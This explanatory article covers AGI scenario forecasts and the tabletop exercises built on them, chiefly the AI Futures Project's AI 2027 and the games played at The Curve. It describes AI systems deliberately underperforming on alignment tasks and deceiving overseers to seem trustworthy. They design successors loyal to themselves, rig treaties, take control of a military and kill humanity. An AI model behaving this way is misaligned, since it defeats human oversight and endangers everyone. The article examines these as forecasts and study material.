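# Tabletop exercises built on published AGI scenario forecasts

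## What scenario forecasts and tabletop exercises are

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future may go, written as a prediction. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which participants play assigned roles in a crisis. A facilitator presents the situation, decides what each action achieves and moves time forward. Since 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he directs, have used the two together to study how the arrival of very capable AI might go. In April 2025 the group published its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*. Researchers, AI company staff, congressional staffers and journalists have played the exercise that goes with it.

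Organisations of all kinds run tabletop exercises. A hospital, for example, might run one to find out whether it could get through a cyberattack. A facilitator tells the head of nursing, the IT manager, the chief pharmacist and the press officer that it is three in the morning and the patient records are inaccessible. Each of them explains what they would do, without touching a real computer. The facilitator then tells them that the pharmacy cannot check doses, a local reporter is on the phone, and the attackers want money by noon. After two hours, the staff may well have found a gap in their plans, such as two departments each expecting the other to call the police. Armed forces run similar exercises about wars, and the AI Futures Project compares its own work to the US military's games about an invasion of Taiwan.

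The crisis in the AI exercises is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as skilled people at every cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every such task. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Kokotajlo said superintelligence would also learn on the job from as little data as a person needs, and would work faster and more cheaply.

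Players worry about two kinds of ending. The first is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule the AI systems that decide what happens. It usually results from a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers can write down how a model should behave and train it to behave that way, but in *AI 2027* they have no reliable way to check whether the training worked. A model that values honesty will behave the same as one that has only learned that honest-looking answers get good ratings, until lying becomes advantageous.

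Concentration of power is an ending in which one person or a small group rules through AI that does exactly what they order. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each run a million copies of a few leading AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything, and whoever controls those minds will not need other humans.

### The story of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company invented to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of computing power, since all of China has roughly 12% of the world's AI-relevant supply.

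OpenBrain plans to build AI that is good at AI research and use it to speed up work on its successors. The scenario expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. In the story, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Over the rest of 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Players need to understand this feedback before anything else because it makes a short lead valuable. At a multiplier of 3, a company makes six months of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months.

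It also gives rivals a reason to steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone who copies them can run the AI. In the story, China's intelligence agencies steal OpenBrain's weights, believing they may be able to do so only once because the company will notice and tighten its security. The published exercise opens in April 2027 of the story. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the American company has just built a superhuman coder (an AI that does the programming work of AI research better and faster than the best engineers) at that point, and China is running a stolen copy.

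Readers often find the theft the least believable part. Kokotajlo defended it to 80,000 Hours by saying that security staff at AI companies had told him Chinese intelligence had probably infiltrated them already and could take what it wanted. He added that the companies could do more to prevent this, for example by keeping research teams apart, but choose not to because it would slow them down. His evidence is private conversations, and he acknowledged that nobody had surveyed the companies' staff.

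After the theft, the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race first, without aiming at any particular outcome, then added the slowdown to show a relatively hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the developers do align it, he expected power to pass by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, which he called "technofeudalism". *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large scenario, opens by predicting that the race will end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

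Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project describes their backgrounds on its site. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024. Eli Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities and ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, after doing safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, then finishing a degree at Harvard, covered the production and use of AI chips. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style, and Jonas Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer, helped run the exercises.

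### The dates

Several newspapers took the year in the title for a confident prediction. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that 2027 was their mode at publication, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The median falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Someone who gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years, has a mode of 2027 and a median at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander explained that they kept the story's dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, and "because it would be annoying to change".

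These forecasts define AGI more strictly than usual, as "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

Their dates first moved later and then earlier again. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also made explicit an assumption that earlier forecasts had left vague, which is that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening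 to slow it.

The latest forecasts, published on 10 November 2026, give much nearer dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose for research over the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The largest single reason for the nearer dates was a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In the most aggressive of their model-based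 forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

Others read the same report more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to inferring superintelligence in 2027 from the report. He argued that METR measured how far AI is automating AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence late mostly doubt the step from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. Collecting data in fields outside AI research might delay that step for a long time, and the METR report contains no evidence on whether it will. Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence in 2027 when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him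 together with the researcher Ege Erdil at the end of November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI more competent than any human expert arriving before 2029.

Tadepalli's objection applies to the exercises as well as the forecast. A game that starts with an AI programmer and reaches superintelligence in an afternoon is built on the assumption that the disputed step from one to the other is short.

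### What each form adds

A written scenario follows one path, and its authors choose what happens at each step. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they take the option that seems most likely to them, although any specific detail is still unlikely. If a story has ten independent turning points and its authors have a 70% chance of being right at each, the chance that the whole story is right is 0.7 to the tenth power, a little under 3%.

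Scenario forecasts can be specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities forecast in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at roughly 70 to 90%. They also recorded a clear miss. The scenario has China merging its AI research into one state-backed effort from mid-2026, and they had seen no sign of that. They were grading their own forecasts, but anyone can repeat the exercise because the predictions have been public from the start. A shorter scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 also did reasonably well. It got many things wrong but anticipated American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

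Scenario forecasts have another weakness that checking them against events does not fix, which is that one team writes both sides of every conflict. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership considers whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one and risk facing tighter security. The same team decided what China would do and how OpenBrain would protect its models. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the two sides. The person playing China can attack, wait or propose a treaty, and the person playing the American president has to respond without knowing what comes next. Each choice changes the other players' options, so two games with the same opening can end very differently. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay on such exercises, argues that playing an adversary or an ally exposes blind spots, and that deciding under time pressure trains a kind of judgment that written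 strategies cannot.

A single game shows only one of those branches, and which one depends heavily on who plays and how the facilitator rules. *Intelligence Rising*, an older AI game from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), began in 2018 as a free role-play in which players could attempt anything, each turn covered two years, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. Its designers later wrote down fixed powers, resources and rules for resolving actions, which made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run them. The AI Futures Project's exercise has stayed closer to the free version, so players have more room to surprise the organisers, and the facilitator's own beliefs about AI affect the result more.

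The group's tabletop exercises start in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group regards as roughly the last point it can predict with any robustness. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario rests largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI's effect on its own development makes those trends much harder to extend, and the group thought events that year could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than the scenario describes.

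### A game in outline

The listing for one session in Montréal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, shows roughly how a game runs. The session uses a later version of the exercise that opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Each participant takes a role: the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, or the AIs themselves. Players are meant to act as their actor realistically would, given what that actor knows and wants. A turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of simulated time. In a typical turn, the company's leadership might put its new model to work on research while the safety team asks for a delay and China tries to break into the data centre. The facilitator, whom the listing calls "Reality", plays everyone else and decides the results of the players'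 actions, rolling dice where the outcome is truly uncertain. In games that participants have described, the AI character's goals are also set by chance, through a dice roll or random draw called the alignment roll. Play stops after three or four hours, and the organisers report that in their own games someone has usually built superintelligence by then.

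## The first games, up to November 2024

### The forecast that stopped at 2026

Kokotajlo was writing scenarios long before he ran games at conferences. In August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI written as a history. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if everything in that account had happened, and continued in the same way. He wanted to find out where the events led, rather than work backwards from a chosen ending, as he argued most storytellers do.

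He had to invent a great deal to get the detail he wanted, and asking himself at every step what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In several places he kept something he thought implausible because he couldn't think of anything more likely. He expected the world to diverge from his story quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held that against him should first produce their own scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

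Kokotajlo's story held up better than he expected. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year, and Kokotajlo said he had mostly asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology. He reasoned that once a model could predict text, developers would train it to write, then have it write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then set up several models to call on one another and check one another's work. He called such arrangements "bureaucracies", and they are close to what developers now call agent frameworks. In the story, progress in 2025 comes from these bureaucracies, when bigger models have gone out of fashion, and useful AI assistants follow in 2026. Kokotajlo thought he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

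Kokotajlo got other predictions wrong. He expected AI to learn to act by playing games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and to play it at expert level by 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI first beat humans at Diplomacy in late 2022. Companies then trained their agents on maths, coding and web research rather than games. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He was most wrong about propaganda. In his story, AI-made persuasion is spreading fast by 2024, when Kamala Harris wins the presidency, and the internet has split into ideological territories by 2026. He conceded to Collier that he had basically been wrong about this, though he could not rule out an influence too subtle for outsiders to see.

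Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story until it reached utopia, extinction or something equally final. He drafted a section on 2027, in which AI took over, but never finished it. In a comment he added after the release of ChatGPT, he explained that he had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online first. In his introduction to *AI 2027*, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025, he said more bluntly that he had lost his nerve. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had accepted the story without noticing where it was heading.

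The problem was probably the method, because a takeover depends on how companies and governments respond to one another, and a lone author has to write every side. In *Daniel Kokotajlo*, an episode of the Win-Win podcast, Boeree and Kurganov (2025) gave a similar rationale for Kokotajlo's wargames, introducing them as a way to forecast how politics and technology would affect each other. They called such games one of the best tools for preparing for superintelligence. They also mentioned that many of the games end with one person taking over the world, whereas the AI took over in the unfinished 2027 draft.

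### Writing a scenario in 75 minutes

Kokotajlo's colleagues also asked other people to write scenarios. Lifland's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) described a session whose participants each wrote a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then read one another's stories in groups of three. Readers said when they would expect superintelligence if they had watched the story come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chance of humans losing power and the chance of a good future. Two people may give different dates because they expect different events next year or because they would draw different conclusions from the same events, and the conditional questions separate these two kinds of disagreement.

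Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the session was a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Lifland was less enthusiastic, as he thought it had mostly made people do something they already wanted to do and that a similar format might be much more valuable. Romeo Dean and a colleague tried a version with a student group. They dropped the questions about other participants' stories and added forecasts for seven AI benchmarks, though in hindsight they would have included only about three.

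The organisers brought a shorter version to The Curve, a November 2024 conference in Berkeley attended by AI safety researchers and people from industry, universities and national security. Their template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, gives each writer 75 minutes to set out a best guess, rather than to entertain or prove a point. Writers spend the first 35 minutes on the run-up to AGI: when it arrives, who builds it and by what training method, how far behind other developers are, which safety techniques the builder uses, who finds out, whether anyone steals the model weights, and what goals the AI has. They spend the other 40 minutes on what follows: whether the AIs automate AI research and how much they speed it up, how long superintelligence takes, who gets to use it, whether countries coordinate, and what happens to humanity and the resources in space.

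The template requires AGI to match the best humans, not just skilled ones. A superintelligence might be as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

Dave Kasten, a former McKinsey consultant, published the story he wrote there as *Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette*. In it, Anthropic builds the first AGI in early to mid-2027 and calls it Shannon. OpenAI is about three months behind, Meta six, and Google nine to twelve. Kasten had advised companies on how they organise themselves, and in his story, organisation decides the race. Anthropic leads because its staff feel safe enough with each other to make frightening decisions a little faster than their rivals. The company tells the government and the public. Once the tests look good enough to risk running Shannon, the company first has it list all the ways it could have turned out misaligned that nobody had thought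 of, and the list is worrying.

Anthropic then has to choose between selling Shannon's labour, which would put many people out of work, and using it to develop superintelligence. It uses most of its capacity for research and sells the labour gradually. Customers send tasks into a sealed environment, and at first the results come out only on paper, after inspection. Some of the research is on detecting misaligned AGIs elsewhere, and Anthropic gives its competitors safety methods it had kept secret. China steals a little from Anthropic and more from the other companies, and pieces together its own AGI.

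Superintelligence does not arrive until about 2037, because developing it takes enormous amounts of computing power. There is no treaty, and nobody wants to slow down. The delay calms the great powers, and in 2029 China decides that it is too early to consider a nuclear strike on San Francisco.

The ten-year gap drew the most objections. One reader could not see what would hold an AGI back for so long when so many people had financial and political reasons to push it further. Kasten replied that this might well be the most mistaken part of the piece, and that he had added it while running out of time, partly to provoke a debate. His intuition was to imagine a world with a few nuclear powers and many other states, in which the nuclear powers spend so much of their material on stopping newcomers that they take a long time to build anything bigger.

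The exercise worked as its designers hoped, since one specific date exposed a disagreement that the phrase "fast takeoff" might have hidden. It also showed how easily a writer can skip the hard parts. An Anthropic model wrote another entry from the conference, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)’s AGI scenario*. In it, Google DeepMind builds AGI in late 2026, careful testing keeps each step under control, and by early 2027 the United Nations has an oversight body with real powers. A reader complained that the story had almost nothing about how anyone had solved the difficult problems. In a tabletop exercise with a person playing China, somebody would have had to win that country's agreement.

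### The first game at The Curve

Kokotajlo's tabletop exercise ran at the same conference, with two groups playing separate games. The scenario was a rapid takeoff in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the group that sat outdoors, played OpenAI. In practice this meant playing its chief executive, Sam Altman, who he assumed would be in full control of the company by then.

During the game, the United States merged its AI efforts into one project. Mowshowitz fought for control of it but lost on a die roll, and he played Elon Musk for the rest of the game.

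By his own account, he did not give alignment much attention, because he did not think Altman would. He gave the alignment team what it insisted on and took its warnings seriously, and he thought this was, if anything, generous to Altman. At one point his side tried to take its concerns to the president, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and never responded. Mowshowitz enjoyed this as the kind of realism a wargame produces. A forecaster is unlikely to write an unanswered message into a scenario, because it makes for a poor plot. The player for NATO and the US allies kept up a running joke about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves.

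The players agreed on a pause near the end. Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to work by then, and presumed the AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

The game still ended well, which Mowshowitz attributed mostly to the alignment roll. The roll had given the AIs, played by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, goals close to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Mowshowitz thought the same play would have ended badly one way or another with a misaligned AI, which he considered far more likely after ordinary safety efforts. The humans deserve a little credit too, because a war or a coup could have led to a bad outcome even with this roll.

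That last thought became one of Mowshowitz's lessons. People who worry about AI concentrate on rescuing futures that are heading for disaster. He thought they should care as much about not ruining the futures that would otherwise go well, depending on how many of those there are. Suppose AI turns out aligned in 40 of 100 possible futures, and humans ruin a quarter of those by fighting over it. Preventing the fights would save ten futures, as many as rescuing one in six of the 60 where AI is misaligned. If AI is aligned in only four, preventing the fights would save one, and almost all the effort should go into rescue. Mowshowitz counts recognising that the game is lost and stopping it as a form of rescue.

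He also noticed how much depended on the order in which AI gains its abilities, especially when it gains superhuman persuasion. If an AI can persuade anyone before it can do much else, it can steer a president while humans still hold all the formal power. If persuasion comes late, humans make the decisive choices with their own judgement. The players cannot look up the correct order, so somebody has to assume one.

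Mowshowitz had argued about this at the conference with people who thought the best human persuaders were already near the limit. He replied that one could start with an imitation of those persuaders and add unlimited time to think, a perfect reading of the listener's reactions, practice against simulated people and no tactical mistakes. The argument convinced nobody, which he found ironic. It makes a good case that persuasion can exceed human ability but leaves open when an AI would reach that level, and the timing is what matters in a game. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast did poorly on propaganda, which is a reason for caution about early dates.

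Mowshowitz, responding to Kulveit's summary of the game, agreed that players will all hand decisions to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because they fear losing to someone who delegates.

### The second game

Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, played in the other group and described the game to the journalist Robert Wright a few days later in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* He remembered the story as set in 2027, while Mowshowitz remembered it as set in 2026. It opened with an AI that could do a corporate employee's everyday work, though weakly, and by the end of the simulated year AIs were more powerful than humans. OpenAI led, and China was slightly behind with much the same technology, some of it possibly stolen. The exercise took four hours.

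Other players played the president, Congress, OpenAI and its American competitors. A participant named Anton, who disagreed about AI with most people at such conferences, played the AIs and had secretly rolled dice to determine their goals. Labenz played the safety teams, the public and the press.

Labenz, playing the safety teams, tested the AI, and Anton told him that it passed everything. But some of the transcripts showed the AI behaving in ways nobody had expected and solving problems by methods nobody understood. Labenz decided that no result could reassure him, because a misaligned AI could pass the same tests and he had only months to work out whether this one was misaligned.

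Labenz therefore gave up on experiments and demanded that OpenAI accept speed limits on its progress, threatening to go to Congress and the public if it refused. The OpenAI player refused because of China. Labenz then had some of the safety staff on his side walk out and blow the whistle, while others stayed because the tests were passing. He thought this split was realistic, since a company in that position can always point to the experts who stayed.

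The whistleblowers had new information to reveal, as OpenAI had not released the AI and the public knew little about it. Congress formed a committee that did little. Labenz had the public respond with mass protests and then with bombings of data centres, but none of this changed the course of the game, except perhaps for the worse. This is weak evidence about how the public would behave, because Labenz improvised the public's reaction while also playing the whistleblowers.

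War with China followed. China's leaders saw that the United States might soon have superintelligence, which would leave them with no options. Labenz compared their position to Japan's after the oil embargo of 1941. To decide events like this, the players each estimated the chances, and the group rolled dice against the average. For example, if the estimates of an American victory averaged 55%, the Americans would win on a roll of 55 or less out of 100. The average for a showdown over Taiwan was close to 50%, which struck Labenz because the AI strategies then popular in Washington assumed that an American lead in AI would be overwhelming.

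Ships sank and chip factories went offline. The president consulted the AI, which offered to win the war if it got control of the military, and the president felt there was no choice but to agree. The AI won decisively without destroying China, whose government then chose a face-saving peace over nuclear escalation. The players dismissed the economic damage, supposing that such capable AIs would soon build new factories. Anton then revealed his roll, which meant that the AI had been mostly benign all along, and things turned out fairly well for everyone.

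Labenz saw this as a test of a plan that several prominent people in AI had recently endorsed, in which the United States would build a lead large enough to beat China in any war and then offer terms that China could not refuse. In the game, China attacked while the lead was still growing, which a government has reason to do if it believes the plan will work. The Cognitive Revolution also carried Wright's argument that American chip controls add to the danger, because China had a reason to keep Taiwan's factories running while it too was getting advanced chips from them. One game cannot show how likely such a war is, and the outcome depended partly on dice and the players' guesses. But the game does show that the plan has a dangerous middle stage, which people leave out when they describe only the end point.

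Wright pressed Labenz on the premise that AI crosses a threshold and then advances rapidly. Labenz answered that the premise was far from a consensus at the conference, though he thought a large majority there took it seriously. He agreed that events would look very different without it. In the game, for example, he gave up on testing because he had only months. On Kasten's timetable, with ten years between AGI and superintelligence, the same safety team could have kept looking for a test it trusted.

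The players may affect a game's outcome as much as its timetable does. Mowshowitz wanted to see people with national security experience play, because someone had told him that the one game played by roughly that kind of group was "rather hopeful in key ways". This is hearsay about a single game, and he wanted to see whether it would happen again. If it did, some of the pessimism in these games would come from the players, many of whom arrive expecting a race that nobody can stop.

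## How the exercises shaped AI 2027, published April 2025

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and his co-authors based *AI 2027* on wargames, extrapolated trends, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Much of the story concerns what presidents, executives and Chinese leaders do under pressure, and the writers would have learned most from the wargames about these decisions. 80,000 Hours put the scenario's audience at about a million visitors in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance also read it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) noted in an article on the group's later proposal, AI 2040.

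### Two drafts and a second ending

The team worked much as Kokotajlo had in 2021. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the most plausible continuation, and went on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. This probably helped with consistency, since a writer who finds in the 2027 section that the plot depends on a theft can go back and ask what security the company would have had in 2025.

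The story branches in October 2027. By then OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and its safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. One clue is that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the AI had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but a committee of company and government representatives has to decide, with only circumstantial evidence and with DeepCent two months behind.

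In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. The first draft also ended this way.

The team wrote the slowdown ending differently. They had no time to write another story from scratch, so they assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change that could plausibly lead to it. In the version they chose, OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to do safety research, the research succeeds, and the race resumes with AIs that people can trust. The race ending is therefore a forecast, while the slowdown ending shows what it might take for humans to stay in control. Kokotajlo said the slowdown ending "depicts humanity getting quite lucky", and the team does not recommend it as a plan. The way they wrote it gives no reason to think the two endings are equally likely.

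Games could influence a scenario written with either method, although neither has an obvious place for them. Anyone choosing the most plausible next event has to judge, for example, how a president would respond to a warning from a safety team. Repeatedly watching people play presidents could change that judgment without the text showing it.

### How many games

The AI Futures Project's site gives three figures for the number of exercises. The introduction to AI 2027 cites "approximately 25 tabletop exercises" as background for the scenario. On the *About Us* page, the group credits experience from "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, and later says it has developed and run over 30.

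The first two figures both refer to games that informed the scenario. They are compatible, since 25 is more than a dozen, and the lower one may just come from an older sentence that nobody updated. The higher figure fits better with "hundreds of different people" having played. The exercise takes 8 to 14 people, so 12 games have room for at most 168 players unless some were unusually large, while 25 have room for 200 to 350. The figure of over 30 seems to cover every game the group had run, including any that came too late to affect the text.

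Neither page gives dates for the games. The dates matter more than the exact number of games, because a game played between the two drafts could have changed the plot, while one played after the plot had settled could do little more than confirm it or raise a late doubt.

The games also overlap with reviewers' feedback, another of the five sources. Over 100 people gave the team feedback, and the reviewers it thanks by name include Mowshowitz, who had played OpenAI at The Curve. A player with firm views on how a company's chief executive would behave could act them out in a game and then repeat them in comments on the draft, and the two sources would then agree because both reflected the same person's views.

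### What the authors credit to the games

AI 2027 acknowledges the exercises' influence most plainly in a box beside the events of October 2027. The AI Futures Project wrote that it was "forced to be much more concrete than in usual discussions" while researching the story and running the exercises, and that this gave the team a much better sense of the strategic landscape.

A game would do this by making players specify what the AI does. At that point in the story AI is more capable than the best humans in most domains, and the team compares predicting its strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A writer may therefore be tempted to say only that the AI finds some way to win. A facilitator has no way to rule on that, so somebody playing the AI has to name the computers it breaks into or the officials it deceives, and then somebody else gets to respond. The written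 story is concrete in the same way. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, because it has more to gain from looking trustworthy and being allowed to design its successor. It is unclear whether that idea came from a game, since the team credits its research and exercises together, and only with making the story more concrete.

When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo why he wanted more research on hardware verification, meaning technology that lets one country check what another is doing with its AI chips, he described the wargames. In many of them, "probably in a majority", he said, players strongly wanted some sort of deal. They worried about misalignment and unemployment, and the American and Chinese sides each feared that the other would use AI to build weapons faster. Their leaders often wanted to agree on what to build and how fast to go, but held back because either side could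 sign and then run self-improving AI in a secret data centre.

His proposal follows from that problem. If inspectors can account for a very large majority of the chips, any left at a hidden site are too few to be much of a threat. Better devices would also show whether a chip was training a new AI or only running an existing one, without revealing state secrets. With present technology, he said, enforcing a deal would basically mean shutting down each other's data centres and sending people to check that the processors were cold.

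Here the games did contribute to a conclusion, but it is a policy recommendation, not an event in *AI 2027*. The evidence is Kokotajlo's recollection of how the games went, not a tally of outcomes.

AI 2027 does not simply record what usually happened in the games. In the games, as Kokotajlo described them, both sides often wanted a deal but could not trust each other to keep it, whereas in the story the American side does not want one. China has an interest in a treaty by August 2027, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. In November, in the race ending, China's leader fears both American-backed regime change and misaligned AI, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he nods. Perhaps the AI Futures Project thought a real president would be less willing to negotiate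 than the people who played one.

### Events with other grounds

The team's reasons for most of the turning points in the story do not depend on games. The arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027 rests largely on METR's measurements of how long a coding task can take a person before AIs usually fail at it. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, AIs would manage most tasks that take a skilled person years by March 2027.

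The AI Futures Project calculated the pace of the takeoff, the scenario's progression to superintelligence. For each step, it estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then adjusted for how much AI would speed them up. For example, if the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take humans 50 months and AI makes the work go ten times faster, the step takes five months, about as long as in the story. Both inputs are judgements, and neither can be checked by playing a game. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, supplied independent forecasts of the timelines and the takeoff.

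For the theft of the weights, the team could draw on Kokotajlo's conversations with security experts and also on *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which built on a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND to forecast how well American and Chinese AI projects would protect their weights and research secrets. In the story, OpenBrain has reached the third level, which is meant to keep out insiders and the best criminal gangs, but states can still get through. The scenario describes the theft in more engineering detail than a tabletop exercise would produce. Some 25 servers each leak about 4% of the model, roughly 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid a conspicuous spike in traffic, and the active operation takes under two hours.

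In AI 2027, the AIs develop misaligned goals because it is hard to tell honesty from the appearance of honesty in training, and because most of the training rewards success at tasks. A separate supplement discusses which goals might result.

AI 2027 bases its robot production in 2028 on an analogy with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team guessed superintelligence could manage such a conversion perhaps five times faster. He reasoned that if Elon Musk builds up industries twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is weak support for a specific number. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander when the scenario came out, disputed the resulting speed and thought a self-sufficient robot economy might take ten years.

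Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he had come to expect hacking to be one of the first AI abilities to alarm governments, partly because AI was already improving especially quickly at coding. The organisers report cyberattacks in every game, which fits his expectation, but his argument about coding does not depend on the exercises.

### Resemblances to the games at The Curve

In the main text, neither the story up to the fork nor the race ending attributes an event to a particular game. Some events resemble what players remembered from The Curve, five months before publication. Labenz's game had whistleblowers and an ineffective Congress. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* and Congress issues subpoenas, but the company carries on because DeepCent is close behind. The president in Labenz's game handed the military to the AI,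 and in the race ending American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Mowshowitz's game had a merged American project, and *AI 2027* has a milder version in which the White House plans to seize trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain.

These parallels are suggestive, but they have several possible explanations. The team may have seen players do these things and put them in the story. Or the ideas may already have been in a draft and reached the players through the facilitator's description of the world. People who worry about AI had also discussed whistleblowers and nationalisation for years, so the team and the players could both have drawn on those discussions. Dated drafts would help separate these explanations. If the whistleblower first appeared in a draft written after the conference, a game would be a likely source.

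The race ending also differs greatly from Labenz's game, which had a war over Taiwan and a mostly benign AI. In the race ending, the two countries arm themselves and then make peace through a treaty that their AIs have rigged.

### The circularity objection

Most of the group's games end with somebody building superintelligence, as AI 2027 does. There is a good argument against treating this as support for the forecast.

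The published exercise takes its opening from the forecast. When play begins, the superhuman coder has already arrived and the theft has already succeeded, so players never find out whether the coder would have arrived on time or the theft would have worked.

The forecast also affects what happens next, because the facilitator decides how capable the AI has become by the next turn. A facilitator who expects superintelligence within a year of the superhuman coder will tell the players it has arrived after a few turns, sooner than one who expects it to take ten years. The people who organised the games behind *AI 2027* were also writing it.

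The team used the games to inform the forecast, so citing the games as evidence for the forecast counts the team's beliefs twice. For example, if a facilitator thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence follows within a year and rolls dice accordingly, about 20 games out of 25 will end with superintelligence. Those 20 games give a reader no reason to move from 80% to 90%, because they reflect the facilitator's estimate and add no information about AI.

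The objection does not defeat the case the team published. They support their claims about the speed of AI progress, the theft and the misaligned goals with measurements, calculations and expert opinion, all of which a critic can attack directly. The games that informed the scenario also came before the finished version, so it did not exactly set their terms. Players at The Curve remembered an opening with a weaker AI than the superhuman coder of the published exercise. But the beliefs of the people who worked on both connected the games to the scenario, so the objection does apply to anyone who counts the endings of games as evidence that superintelligence is near or that a takeover is likely.

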